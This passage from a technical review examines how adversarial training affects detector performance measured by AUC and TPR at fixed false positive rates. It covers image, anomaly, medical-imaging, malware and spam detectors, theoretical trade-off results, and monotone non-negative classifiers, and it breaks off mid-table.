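with the maximum at α = m. Since m now appears only to the first power, this part also splits into one term per input. Training minimises the result over the weights, a and b, and maximises it over α. Mathematicians call this a saddle-point problem, after a surface that curves up in some directions and down in others.

Adding an attacker complicates the optimisation again, because the attacker's maximisation falls between the minimisation over the weights and the minimisation over a and b. Hou and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the altered input, which makes the objective concave in the attacker's changes and allows them to reorder the steps. They can then compute the attack on each input separately. But the model trains on a modified objective, and their convergence proof applies to that version under further smoothness assumptions.

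The saddle-point form helps more with the weight update than with the attack. In the weight update, the right step for one input depends on the scores of the other class, but the attack could in principle treat each input separately even in the pairwise form.

*DRAUC* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reformulation to a different threat, in which the test data as a whole differs from the training data. It limits the average change across the dataset instead of the change to each input, so an adversary can use most of the allowed change on the rare class. Suppose a model's score equals its input, with one positive at 0.99 and 99 negatives at 0.01. Moving all 100 inputs to 0.0198 ties their scores and removes the ranking, but the average squared change is below 0.01 because only the positive moves far.

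Training on that data would teach the model to label examples as positive even when they look almost exactly like negatives. *DRAUC* addresses this by setting a separate budget for each class. Separate budgets would also suit many security problems, since a near-zero budget for the negatives approximates a one-sided attack.

### AdAUC's measurements

Hou and colleagues tested AdAUC on three datasets of small images, each converted into a two-class problem with about one positive per nine negatives. They trained the same type of network with either an ordinary classification loss or the AUC loss, and with or without adversarial training. In a further variant, the attacks started weak and grew stronger during training. The table gives the results for the CIFAR-10 photographs and the MNIST handwritten digits.

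| Dataset | Loss | Adversarial training | Clean AUC | AUC under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | none | 0.7264 | 0.0044 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | standard | 0.6659 | 0.2344 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | gradual | 0.6833 | 0.4319 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUC | none | 0.7885 | 0.0064 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUC | standard | 0.7347 | 0.4224 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUC | gradual | 0.7528 | 0.5283 |
| MNIST | ordinary | none | 0.9736 | 0.0002 |
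| MNIST | ordinary | standard | 0.9488 | 0.8615 |
| MNIST | ordinary | gradual | 0.9547 | 0.8816 |
| MNIST | AUC | none | 0.9904 | 0.3913 |
| MNIST | AUC | standard | 0.9772 | 0.9382 |
| MNIST | AUC | gradual | 0.9852 | 0.9323 |

Adversarial training lowered clean AUC in every comparison, by between 0.005 and 0.061, and raised attacked AUC by far more. The attacked AUC of 0.0064 for the undefended CIFAR-10 model looks out of place and may be a misprint, because the same model scored 0.1892 under 10-step PGD and 0.0573 and 0.0740 under two other strong attacks. Using 0.0573 instead would reduce the gradual variant's gain in attacked AUC from 0.52 to 0.47, which is still more than ten times its 0.036 drop in clean AUC.

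On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the detector's attacked AUC from near 0, an almost perfectly reversed ranking, to at best barely above the 0.5 that random scores would give. An operator could do little with that detector. On MNIST, the attacked AUC was about 0.93, which reflects a useful ranking. The attack altered both classes, so an attacker who could alter only one would probably do less damage with the same budget.

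Comparing models that differ in both loss function and adversarial training can hide the drop in clean AUC from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the gradual model with the AUC loss has a clean AUC 0.036 lower than the undefended model with the same loss. But its clean AUC is higher than that of the undefended model with the ordinary loss (0.7528 against 0.7264), so comparing only those two would suggest that the defence had improved clean performance.

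With the AUC loss and gradual training, clean AUC fell by 0.005 on MNIST and by much more on CIFAR-10. Under the equal-spread normal model, however, the separation between the classes shrank more on MNIST (by 0.24 standard deviations) than on CIFAR-10 (by 0.17).

These results date from 2022, so they do not show what current methods can achieve. They also contain no TPR at a low FPR.

### Anomaly detection and medical images

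Research on anomaly detection reports AUC more often than most work on robustness. An anomaly detector learns what normal inputs look like and gives high scores to anything else. Undefended detectors tend to perform very badly under attack. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests ten earlier detectors on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. The seven ordinary ones had attacked AUCs between 0.007 and 0.166. The three trained for robustness had attacked AUCs between 0.020 and 0.296, which is still worse than random. On MNIST, the same three ranged from 0.286 to 0.773, so attacked AUC depends heavily on how difficult the data is.

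Newer training methods do better. *RODEO* (2025) combines adversarial training with artificially generated anomalies. With each CIFAR-10 class treated in turn as normal, its AUC averaged 0.874 on clean images, 0.702 under 1,000 steps of PGD and 0.693 under AutoAttack. AUC varied widely by class, from 0.973 clean and 0.800 under AutoAttack for the easiest to 0.740 and 0.536 for the hardest. An operator whose problem resembles the hardest class would get little protection despite the good average.

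A defence for detectors that see only a few normal examples had a smaller effect on clean AUC. On three sets of photographs of manufactured products, *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports undefended AUCs above 0.75 on clean images and between about 0.21 and 0.34 under attack. With four normal examples, the defence raised attacked AUC to 0.762, 0.618 and 0.594, while clean AUC stayed within 0.002, 0.020 and 0.031 of the undefended values. Clean performance fell more on a related task, locating the defect within the image, where the score on one dataset dropped from 90.5% to 84.4%.

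AUC can also understate how much a hardened detector degrades under a stronger attack. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports AUC and the FPR at the threshold that gives a TPR of 95%. When the attack budget rose to 16, AUC fell by 6.72% but the FPR doubled, so an operator who must keep TPR at 95% would have twice as many false alarms.

In medical imaging, how much adversarial training lowers clean AUC seems to depend on the amount of training data and on a detail of network design. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained networks on knee MRI scans, CT scans of the lungs and chest X-rays. Standard adversarial training significantly lowered clean AUC on the small MRI (917 scans) and CT (888 scans) datasets. The drop was smaller on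 the 191,027 X-rays.

Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, rescales a network's internal signals according to their average and spread in the current batch. Attacked images have different averages and spreads from clean ones, so layers fitted to a mixture may suit neither. Han and colleagues gave the network two sets of these layers, one for clean batches and one for attacked batches. Its clean AUC did not differ significantly from that of ordinary training on any of the three datasets. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network with two sets of layers closely matched the standard one.

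The result is encouraging, but a finding of "no significant difference" on fewer than a thousand scans could miss a modest loss. The network also processes clean images through one set of layers and attacked images through another, but a deployed system receives images without labels showing which ones an attacker has altered. A fair test would measure the clean and attacked curves through the same set of layers, or include the mechanism that chooses which set to use.

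### Malware

Image attacks can change any pixel slightly, but an altered malicious program still has to run. This makes choosing a training attack more complicated for malware, and the choice strongly affects the result.

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, hardened a commercial antivirus model that classifies programs from reports of their behaviour. Their method, AutoRobust, trains a software agent to evade the model by adding or replacing entries in a report, such as file names, without changing what the program does. It then retrains the model on the reports that evaded detection, along with the clean ones. After 15 rounds, the evasion rate for a freshly trained agent fell from 73.8% to 0% when the agent was allowed 1,000 changes, and from 80.2% to 1.6% when it was allowed 2,000.

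Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 99.0% to 99.1%. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that 15 extra rounds of training helped the hardened model and that the altered reports reduced overfitting. A comparison model trained on gradient-based attacks had the same rise in clean accuracy, yet the agent with 1,000 changes still evaded it 72.2% of the time, which suggests that robustness itself did not cause the rise. A clean baseline with the same extra training would have settled the question. The task was also fairly easy, with malware from only three families, so accuracy close to 99% left little room to detect a trade-off.

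For Android malware, the effect of adversarial training on clean performance varies more and depends heavily on the type of classifier. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) tested different combinations of datasets, features, classifiers and training attacks. They measured clean performance by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, at a single threshold. With one common set of features, a neural network had an F1 of 88.9% before adversarial training and between 88.8% and 90.4% after it, while a linear classifier fell from 86.1% to 72.6% in the worst case. Bostani and colleagues attribute the difference to the neural network's ability to bend its decision boundary around the attacked examples, whereas a linear classifier has to move the whole boundary.

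The attack used in training also mattered. Training the same linear classifier on attacks that real apps could carry out reduced F1 only to 85.1%. Unrealistic attacks can produce combinations of features that no working app would have, and learning to flag them may cause errors on ordinary apps. But training on realistic attacks did not always give broad protection. A neural network trained against one of them scored 63.6% for robustness against that attack and 0.3% against another, while training on an unrealistic attack gave 59.3% and 48.4% respectively. Differences in the inputs may explain why gradient-based training helped here but failed in the antivirus study. The Android classifiers used fixed lists of features that are either present or absent, while the antivirus model took reports of any length as input, and many gradient-based changes to those reports correspond to nothing a program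 could do.

### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

The accuracy and F1 figures above don't compare detection at a matched FPR. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) make this comparison in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* by setting each model's threshold to give the same FPR on a shared set of harmless programs. They studied a Windows malware detector that is retrained monthly to keep up with new threats, and averaged their results over five months and FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

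They used two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. The detector converts each program into an image, and PGD slightly alters every pixel of that image, using full knowledge of the model. MalGuise changes the program itself by rerouting some of its function calls, and uses only the detector's score. They tried each attack on only the recent training programs and on both the recent and older ones.

The success rates below count only malware that the model would have caught without the attack. The last column roughly estimates TPR under the MalGuise attack by multiplying clean TPR by the share of attacks that failed.

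| Adversarial training | Clean TPR | PGD success | MalGuise success | Estimated TPR under MalGuise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% | 61% |
| PGD, old and recent programs | 60.1% | 15.6% | 14.8% | 51% |
| MalGuise, recent programs only | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% | 66% |
| MalGuise, old and recent programs | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% | 30% |

The PGD figures use a budget of 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The PGD-trained row is for the variant that uses KL divergence to select its changes to older programs.

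The last row has the lowest MalGuise success rate and by far the worst detection. Li and colleagues describe the drop in its clean performance as 32–44%, but these are percentage points. TPR fell by 39 points on average, so the detector lost more than half of the malware it used to catch. Under MalGuise it would catch about half as much as the undefended detector, even though it is harder to fool on the malware it does recognise. The success rate excludes missed malware, so it can make a poor detector look robust.

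The estimates are probably optimistic. To compare models on equal terms, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught, which leaves out the harder cases. But the gap between the last row and the others is too large for this to explain.

The collapse probably happened because the altered programs replaced the unaltered versions of the older malware in training. Li and colleagues argue that MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so the model learned from examples that resembled neither ordinary malware nor later attacks. Generating the examples also made training 76.8 times slower. Altering only the recent malware avoided nearly all of the loss in performance on clean data and took 3.2 times as long as ordinary training.

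With a budget of 2 steps, altering the older programs as well reduced PGD's success rate from 28.6% to between 3.2% and 3.7%, with similar clean TPR. But an attacker using 8 steps still evaded these models 76% to 87% of the time. Training at 8 steps made the models much more resistant to this stronger attack but lowered clean TPR by 10 to 16 points.

Neither kind of training protected against the other attack. PGD still evaded the MalGuise-trained detectors every time, and the PGD-trained detectors were about as vulnerable to MalGuise as the undefended one. Li and colleagues propose running one detector of each kind and flagging a program if either one does. An attacker would then have to evade both, but false alarms on different programs would add up. Keeping the overall FPR at its old level would require higher thresholds, which would further reduce each detector's detection rate.

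## Why a robust classifier can do worse on clean data

Some features help a classifier on ordinary data but are easy for an attacker to change. A classifier that ignores them is harder to fool but loses the information they carry. Researchers disagree about how much of the drop in clean performance this explains, and how much comes from scarce data or imperfect training. Most theorems about this trade-off concern accuracy at one threshold, so they may not hold for the whole ROC curve.

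### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Suppose a detector measures 101 features of each input. One feature is strong, with a mean of +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. The other hundred are weak, with means of +0.2 and −0.2. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.4, which is just enough to make a positive's weak features look like those of a typical negative.

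A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight wⱼ and adds up the results. Its scores follow the equal-spread normal model, with

d′ = 2 Σ wⱼμⱼ / √(Σ wⱼ²),

where μⱼ is the feature's mean for positives. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when the weights are proportional to the means. The best clean rule therefore gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature 0.2, so d′ = 2√(1 + 100 × 0.04) = 4.47. A single weak feature has an AUC of only 0.611, but the hundred together reach 0.998, well above the strong feature's 0.921.

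To lower a positive's score, the attacker moves every feature by the full budget ε against the sign of its weight. A one-sided attack gives

d′ = (2 Σ wⱼμⱼ − ε Σ|wⱼ|) / √(Σ wⱼ²).

A two-sided attack also raises the negatives' scores, which doubles the subtracted term. If no weight is negative, the top line becomes 2 Σ wⱼ(μⱼ − ε), as if the attack had reduced every feature's mean by ε. The strong feature's effective mean falls to 0.6 and each weak feature's to −0.2, so any weight on a weak feature helps the attacker, and the best robust rule uses only the strong feature.

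Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) prove the general version in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. Against a two-sided attack that can change each feature by up to a given budget, the best linear rule weights each feature by how far its mean exceeds the budget and ignores features whose means fall below it.

A one-sided attack does half the damage, so the means fall by ε/2, or 0.2. The weak features then add noise but no separation, and the strong feature alone is again best. The table compares the two rules with a compromise that keeps a small weight on each weak feature.

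| Weight on each weak feature | Clean AUC | One-sided attacked AUC | Two-sided attacked AUC | Clean TPR at 1% FPR | One-sided attacked TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (best clean rule) | 0.999 | 0.694 | 0.016 | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| 0.05 (compromise) | 0.994 | 0.844 | 0.306 | 89.5% | 18.5% |
| 0 (best robust rule) | 0.921 | 0.871 | 0.802 | 37.2% | 23.4% |

AUC shows little of the loss on clean data because it changes little when the separation between the classes, d′, is high, even if d′ more than halves, as it does here. Moving from the best clean rule to the best robust one lowers clean AUC by 0.078 and raises one-sided attacked AUC by 0.177, so the gain looks more than twice as large as the loss. But at an FPR of 1%, clean TPR falls by 61 percentage points and attacked TPR rises by only 18. At an FPR of 0.1%, clean TPR falls from 92% to 14%, while attacked TPR rises from 1%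 to 7%.

The compromise is a much better trade-off against a one-sided attack. Its detection rate on attacked positives is about 5 points lower than that of the best robust rule, but it detects 89.5% of clean positives instead of 37.2%. Under a two-sided attack, however, it ranks inputs worse than chance.

The drop on clean data also depends strongly on the budget. For two-sided budgets of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, the best robust rule has a clean TPR of 97.6%, 92.3% and 37.2% at an FPR of 1%. The drop stays small until the budget approaches the weak features' means, at which point the detector loses nearly all the benefit of those features.

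Preparing for the wrong kind of attack can therefore reduce detection on both clean and attacked data. Suppose the real attack is one-sided with a budget of 0.3. The best rule still uses the weak features, and at an FPR of 1% it detects 92% of clean positives and 36% of attacked ones. A rule designed for a two-sided attack with the same budget would discard the weak features and, at the same FPR, detect only 37% of clean positives and 27% of attacked ones. Standard adversarial training is designed for two-sided attacks, because it attacks the training inputs of both classes.

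### Useful but fragile features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a model similar to the worked one to prove that the conflict can be unavoidable. Its strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the true class with probability p, for example 95%. The weak features are normally distributed, with mean +η for one class and −η for the other. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, averaging them gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can reverse every weak feature's mean while barely affecting the strong feature.

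Their theorem applies to every classifier, linear or not. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under an attack with a budget of 2η or more is at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. More data doesn't help, because the conflict comes from the features.

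Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were only weakly related to the class, and adversarial training did not. Using only the pixels most closely related to the class also produced a robust classifier, without adversarial training. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These results support the explanation for a simple task and classifier, but they don't show how much of the drop it accounts for in a large network.

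The theorem concerns accuracy under a two-sided attack. The conflict is much milder for a ROC curve when the attack is one-sided. Suppose the attacker shifts every weak feature of each positive by 2η. The positives' weak features then have the same distribution as the negatives', so only the strong feature distinguishes the classes. It is +1 for 95% of positives and 5% of negatives. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test between two known distributions, TPR can be at most 19 times FPR. No classifier can therefore detect more than 19% of attacked positives at an FPR of 1%, or have an AUC above 0.95 under this attack.

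A classifier can reach both limits with little loss on clean data if it ranks inputs by the sign of the strong feature and uses the average of the weak features only to break ties. With the 10,000 weak features above, its clean AUC is 0.9975, compared with almost exactly 1 for the weak features alone. At an FPR of 1%, it detects about 95% of clean positives and 19% of attacked ones. The weak features still help on clean data, and the attacker can at most make them useless.

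Under a two-sided attack, the tie-breaking hurts the defender, and the same classifier's AUC falls to 0.90. A classifier using only the strong feature would keep an AUC of 0.95. So the proof of a conflict in accuracy doesn't imply an equally large conflict in AUC, and the difference between the two depends on which classes the attacker can alter.

### Class imbalance and the threshold

Dobriban and colleagues find that accuracy on clean data and accuracy under attack also conflict when one class is more common than the other. They study two normally distributed classes and an attacker who can move each input up to a fixed straight-line distance. The same classifier is best on clean and attacked data if the classes are equally common, but the best threshold differs between the two if they are not.

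In one of their examples, 20% of inputs are positive, the class means are 2 standard deviations apart, and the attacker can move any input by 0.5. Their formulas give these results:

| Threshold chosen for | Clean TPR | Clean FPR | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean accuracy | 62% | 4.5% | 88.8% | 79.2% |
| attacked accuracy | 35% | 0.9% | 86.3% | 81.4% |

The robust choice lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points, yet both rows are points on the same ROC curve, with a clean AUC of 0.921. An operator who sets the threshold by FPR would choose the same operating point for both classifiers and see no clean drop at all. (The robust threshold is also of little practical use, since flagging nothing would be 80% accurate with or without an attack.)

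Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, examine class imbalance when the attacker has a separate limit on each feature. Ordinarily, the best clean classifier makes the most errors when the classes are equally common. They show that the clean error of the best robust classifier can instead rise as one class becomes slightly more common than the other. In their formula, too, the class proportions affect only the threshold. The weights depend on the class means, the variation within each class and the attack budget, so changing the proportions does not change the ROC curve.

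In these models, class imbalance can lower clean accuracy but not clean AUC. In real training, however, a dataset with few positives also gives the model few positive examples to learn from, which can worsen its ranking and lower AUC.

The same mathematics shows that the type of budget matters as much as its size. An attacker with a limit of ε on the overall change can move a linear classifier's score by ε standard deviations, whatever its weights. Every rule loses the same separation, so the rule that is best on clean data is also best under attack. In the worked model, an attacker limited to an overall change of 0.4 would reduce d′ from 4.47 to 4.07 for the rule that uses all the features, and from 2 to 1.6 for the strong feature alone. Discarding the weak features would therefore lower d′ on both clean and attacked data. The weak features are fragile only if the attacker can change all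 hundred at once.

### Too few examples

The results so far assume that the designer knows exactly how the features behave. A real classifier learns from a limited sample, and adversarial training can generalise poorly from it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that adding training examples can make a model perform worse on clean data, even when the examples are correctly labelled.

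Their example has three input features. Suppose the true value of an input is x₁ + x₃, so x₂ is irrelevant. The first training example is (0, 0, 1), with value 1. Many linear models fit it, and the training method picks the one with the smallest weights, (0, 0, 1). Now add the example (1, 1, 0), also with value 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The second example moves the weight on x₁ closer to its correct value of 1, but it also gives weight to the irrelevant x₂.

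Whether this helps depends on how much each feature varies. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Raghunathan and colleagues prove their results for this kind of error in regression, where the model predicts a number. Adding the second example can also worsen the model's ranking of inputs. If x₃ has a variance of 1, the features are normal and independent, and the positives are inputs with a true value above zero, clean AUC falls from 0.833 to 0.753.

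Enough training examples in enough directions would remove the error, because only the true weights would fit them all. If this explanation is right, the drop in performance on clean data should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10.

They then tested a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary classifier first labels a large set of new, unlabelled images. A second, robust model then trains on both the original and the new images, with separate penalties for errors on clean images and errors under attack. The new images keep the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's on inputs away from the original training points. For linear regression with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that the robust model does no worse on clean data than the ordinary model.

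The CIFAR-10 results used 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| adversarial, with PGD | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| robust self-training, with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
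| robust self-training, with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised both clean and attacked accuracy for each robust method. They also helped the ordinary classifier, so the fair comparison is between robust and ordinary models that were both trained with them. In that comparison, the drop in clean accuracy shrank from 7.9 to 4.6 points for PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. The extra data removed about two fifths of the drop, which suggests that scarce data was an important cause, though not necessarily the only one. The attacked accuracies come from a single type of attack, so they may be too high.

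Tsipras and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their experiments, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on handwritten digits, and lowered it when the set was large. They suggest that with few examples, the altered inputs act as useful extra data and stop the model from learning accidental patterns.

The two findings may describe different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which the drop in performance on clean data first grows with the amount of data and then disappears if the attacker is weak. If the attacker is strong enough to change what the correct answer should be, the drop remains even with unlimited data. Min and colleagues checked this pattern only in simulations, so whether it reconciles the two findings is still unsettled.

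With very little training data, adversarial training can even increase a classifier's error under attack. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) examines attacks that visibly change an image, such as masking a 2×2 block of pixels. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave a higher error under this masking attack than ordinary training did, although it helped on larger sets. When this happens, the defence has no gain under attack to offset its loss on clean data.

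Small samples are common in security and medicine, where positives are often rare. The medical imaging results in the previous section fit this explanation, since performance on clean data dropped less on the large dataset than on the two small ones. But the datasets also differed in image type and diagnosis, so sample size may not be the only reason.

### Conflicting gradients and complicated boundaries

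The optimisation method used in training can add to the drop in performance on clean data. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, divides the error under attack into the ordinary error on clean inputs and the boundary error, which comes from inputs that the model classifies correctly until the attacker moves them across the decision boundary.

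In the worked model with equally common classes and a threshold of 0, the best clean rule has an error of 1.3% on clean data and 93.6% under a two-sided attack, so nearly all its error under attack is boundary error. A rule that uses only the strong feature has an error of 15.9% on clean data and 27.4% under the same attack. Misranked pairs, which determine AUC, can be divided in a similar way if the attack only lowers positives' scores and raises negatives'. The pairs misranked under attack are then those already misranked on clean data, plus those that the attack reverses.

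Reducing the two parts at once can require opposite changes to the model. If the rule that uses only the strong feature is changed to give one weak feature a tiny weight, the clean d′ rises at a rate of 0.4 per unit of weight, and the d′ under a two-sided attack falls at the same rate. A training step that improves one therefore harms the other. Under a one-sided attack, the second rate is zero, so a small weight improves clean performance with almost no loss of robustness. This is why the compromise in the first table did so well.

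In this model, no choice of weights avoids the conflict. In a neural network, part of the conflict may come from the training method instead. Wang and colleagues attribute this part to inputs close to the decision boundary. Adversarial training trains the model to give the same answer throughout a small region around every training input. Near the boundary, regions from different classes are close together, so the boundary has to bend around each one. The resulting boundary fits the training data but leaves small pockets where the model misclassifies new inputs.

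The previous section's experiment with weaker perturbations to these inputs supports this account. Earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions about such inputs. Some gave them more weight in training because they seemed the most informative, and others perturbed them less because they seemed to do harm.

It is unclear how much this remedy would help a detector that runs at a low FPR. Wang and colleagues used the model's ordinary classification rule to identify the boundary inputs. A detector with an FPR of 0.1% has a much higher threshold, so different inputs lie close to it. Clean accuracy could therefore improve while TPR at the left edge of the ROC curve stayed the same.

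Changing the training labels can also reduce the loss of accuracy on clean data. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. Adversarial training raised a standard network's clean error from 20.9% to 32.2%. They then gave the attacked images an extra label marking them as altered, while keeping most of the weight on the original class. With the same images and network, clean error fell to 26.7%, which reversed about half the increase.

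The robustness results need more caution. Error under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 70.3% with standard adversarial training to 32.7% with the extra labels. Such a large drop from changing the labels could be a sign of gradient masking, and Amerehi and Healy did not report a stronger or adaptive attack that would rule it out.

They also found that the drop in clean accuracy was uneven across classes. The standard deviation of the per-class error rates rose from 15.7 to 17.8 points with adversarial training. A detector with several kinds of positives could have the same problem. A small average fall in TPR might come from losing most detections of one malware family, which the overall ROC curve would not show.

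### Is the clean drop inherent?

The strongest argument that robustness need not lower clean performance is that the classes may be far enough apart for a classifier to have both. Suppose every possible image of a cat is more than 2ε away from every possible image of a dog. If an attacker changes a cat image by at most ε, the result is still within ε of the original and more than ε from any dog image. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest possible image would therefore be right on every clean and attacked input, with an AUC of 1 on both.

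According to Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in standard image benchmarks are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. The data alone therefore cannot explain the drop in performance on clean images in those benchmarks. Raghunathan and colleagues make a similar argument from human vision. People give the same answer before and after an attack if the perturbation is too small for them to notice, so an accurate and robust classifier already exists.

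Tsipras and colleagues dispute that inference. Some models outscore people on certain benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier is possible, but not that it can match the best clean performance. They add that even where a perfect classifier exists, current models may rely on fragile features and would lose accuracy if training stopped them from using those features.

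Knowing that a perfect classifier exists also doesn't show how to find it. The nearest-image rule needs images of every possible cat and dog, but a real model has only its training set. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues cite several results showing that robust classifiers need more examples than ordinary ones, even when the classes are well separated. An operator with a fixed dataset can therefore be unable to avoid a drop in performance on clean data, even when a perfect classifier exists.

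The theorems that find an inherent conflict apply only when the classes overlap or the attacker can reverse features. For two normally distributed classes, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that the conflict disappears entirely only under strict conditions. If the features vary independently, all those that distinguish the classes must have means of the same size, at least as large as the attacker's budget. They consider this very unlikely in practice. But they also show that the loss in clean accuracy can be small, because for small budgets it grows only with the square of the budget.

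In the worked model, at a budget of 0.1 and with equally common classes, their formula puts the loss in clean accuracy at no more than 0.4 points, and the actual loss is 0.3 points. A budget of 0.4 is too large for the formula to apply, and the loss is 14.6 points. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues note that practical training methods rarely come close to the theoretical optimum, which suggests that part of the drop observed in practice comes from the methods.

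On image benchmarks, the evidence suggests that much of the drop in clean accuracy is avoidable. The classes are well separated, extra data removes part of the drop, and changes in training remove more of it. No experiment described here eliminates the drop while keeping the model robust to small per-pixel attacks. Training against some other attacks did not lower clean accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained models to withstand rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

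That evidence may not transfer to malware, spam or fraud, where an attacker may be able to copy any number of harmless features into a malicious input. If these edits can make a positive identical to a real negative in every feature the detector measures, no amount of data will separate the classes under attack. The detector then has to rely on features the attacker cannot change, or it will detect fewer positives under attack.

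An operator can get some evidence about the cause by training the ordinary and robust models on a quarter, half and all of the available data, and comparing their clean TPRs at the same FPR each time. If the gap in TPR shrinks steadily as the data grows, that suggests more data would help. A constant gap is harder to interpret, because the cause could be fragile features or a poor training method.

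## Hardening by restricting what the classifier may use

An attacker gains nothing by copying harmless features into a malicious file if the detector cannot count those features in the file's favour. Several defences build this restriction into the classifier, and some come with a short proof that adding such features cannot help the attacker. However, the restriction also prevents the classifier from using information that it would otherwise use on clean data.

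### The additive attack and a two-line proof

An additive attack inserts content without removing any. Malware authors favour it because removing code can break a program, whereas a program still runs with an unused section of harmless-looking bytes at the end. Spammers add "good words" typical of legitimate mail. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which nine of ten studies on evading detectors of malicious PDFs used only additions. In the paper's own tests, seven added words got every spam message past one filter, and four were enough for another.

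Suppose a linear detector gives a file the score s(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b, where each feature xⱼ is 1 if the file contains some item and 0 if it doesn't. Adding content can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse, so the altered file x′ has x′ⱼ ≥ xⱼ for every feature. If no weight is negative,

s(x′) − s(x) = Σ wⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0,

because every term is the product of two non-negative numbers. A flagged file therefore stays flagged, whatever the threshold. A classifier with this property is monotone: its score can never fall when features are added. A neural network is also monotone if none of its weights is negative and its activation functions never decrease, because each layer then turns a rise in its inputs into a rise, or no change, in its outputs.

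An attacker who can only add features cannot lower a monotone classifier's score. The ROC curve under attack is therefore the same as the clean curve, so you can report it without running an attack or guessing the attacker's budget.

### The price of ignoring harmless evidence

Suppose a suspicious feature appears in 80% of malware and 10% of harmless files, and a reassuring feature appears in 10% of malware and 80% of harmless files, independently within each class. An ordinary detector ranks files with only the suspicious feature highest and files with only the reassuring feature lowest. A monotone detector cannot lower a file's score for having the reassuring feature, so it does best by ignoring that feature and loses the information it carries. The attacker then adds the reassuring feature to every malicious file.

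| Detector | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Clean TPR at 2% FPR | Attacked TPR at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.941 | 0.752 | 72% | 0% |
| Monotone | 0.850 | 0.850 | 16% | 16% |

The monotone detector loses about as much AUC on clean data as it gains under attack. At an FPR of 2%, however, its TPR is 56 percentage points lower on clean data and only 16 points higher under attack. The ordinary detector uses the reassuring feature to clear harmless files that look suspicious. The monotone detector can't use that feature this way, so it can reach an FPR of 2% only by flagging a random fifth of the files with the suspicious feature.

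### Non-negative networks

Fleshman and colleagues tested the restriction on two malware detectors, using two million Windows files for training and 80,000 for testing. One, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The other, an n-gram model, is a logistic regression that checks which six-byte sequences a file contains. They also tested filters on two public email collections, from 2006 and 2007. To train the non-negative versions, they reset any negative weight to zero after each update.

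The attacker had full knowledge of each model. Against MalConv, the attacker appended a section to each of 1,000 malicious files and used gradients to choose the section's bytes. Against the other models, the attacker added the sequences or words with the most negative weights.

| Detector | Weights | Clean AUC | Clean recall | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | ordinary | 0.981 | 97.2% | 95.4% |
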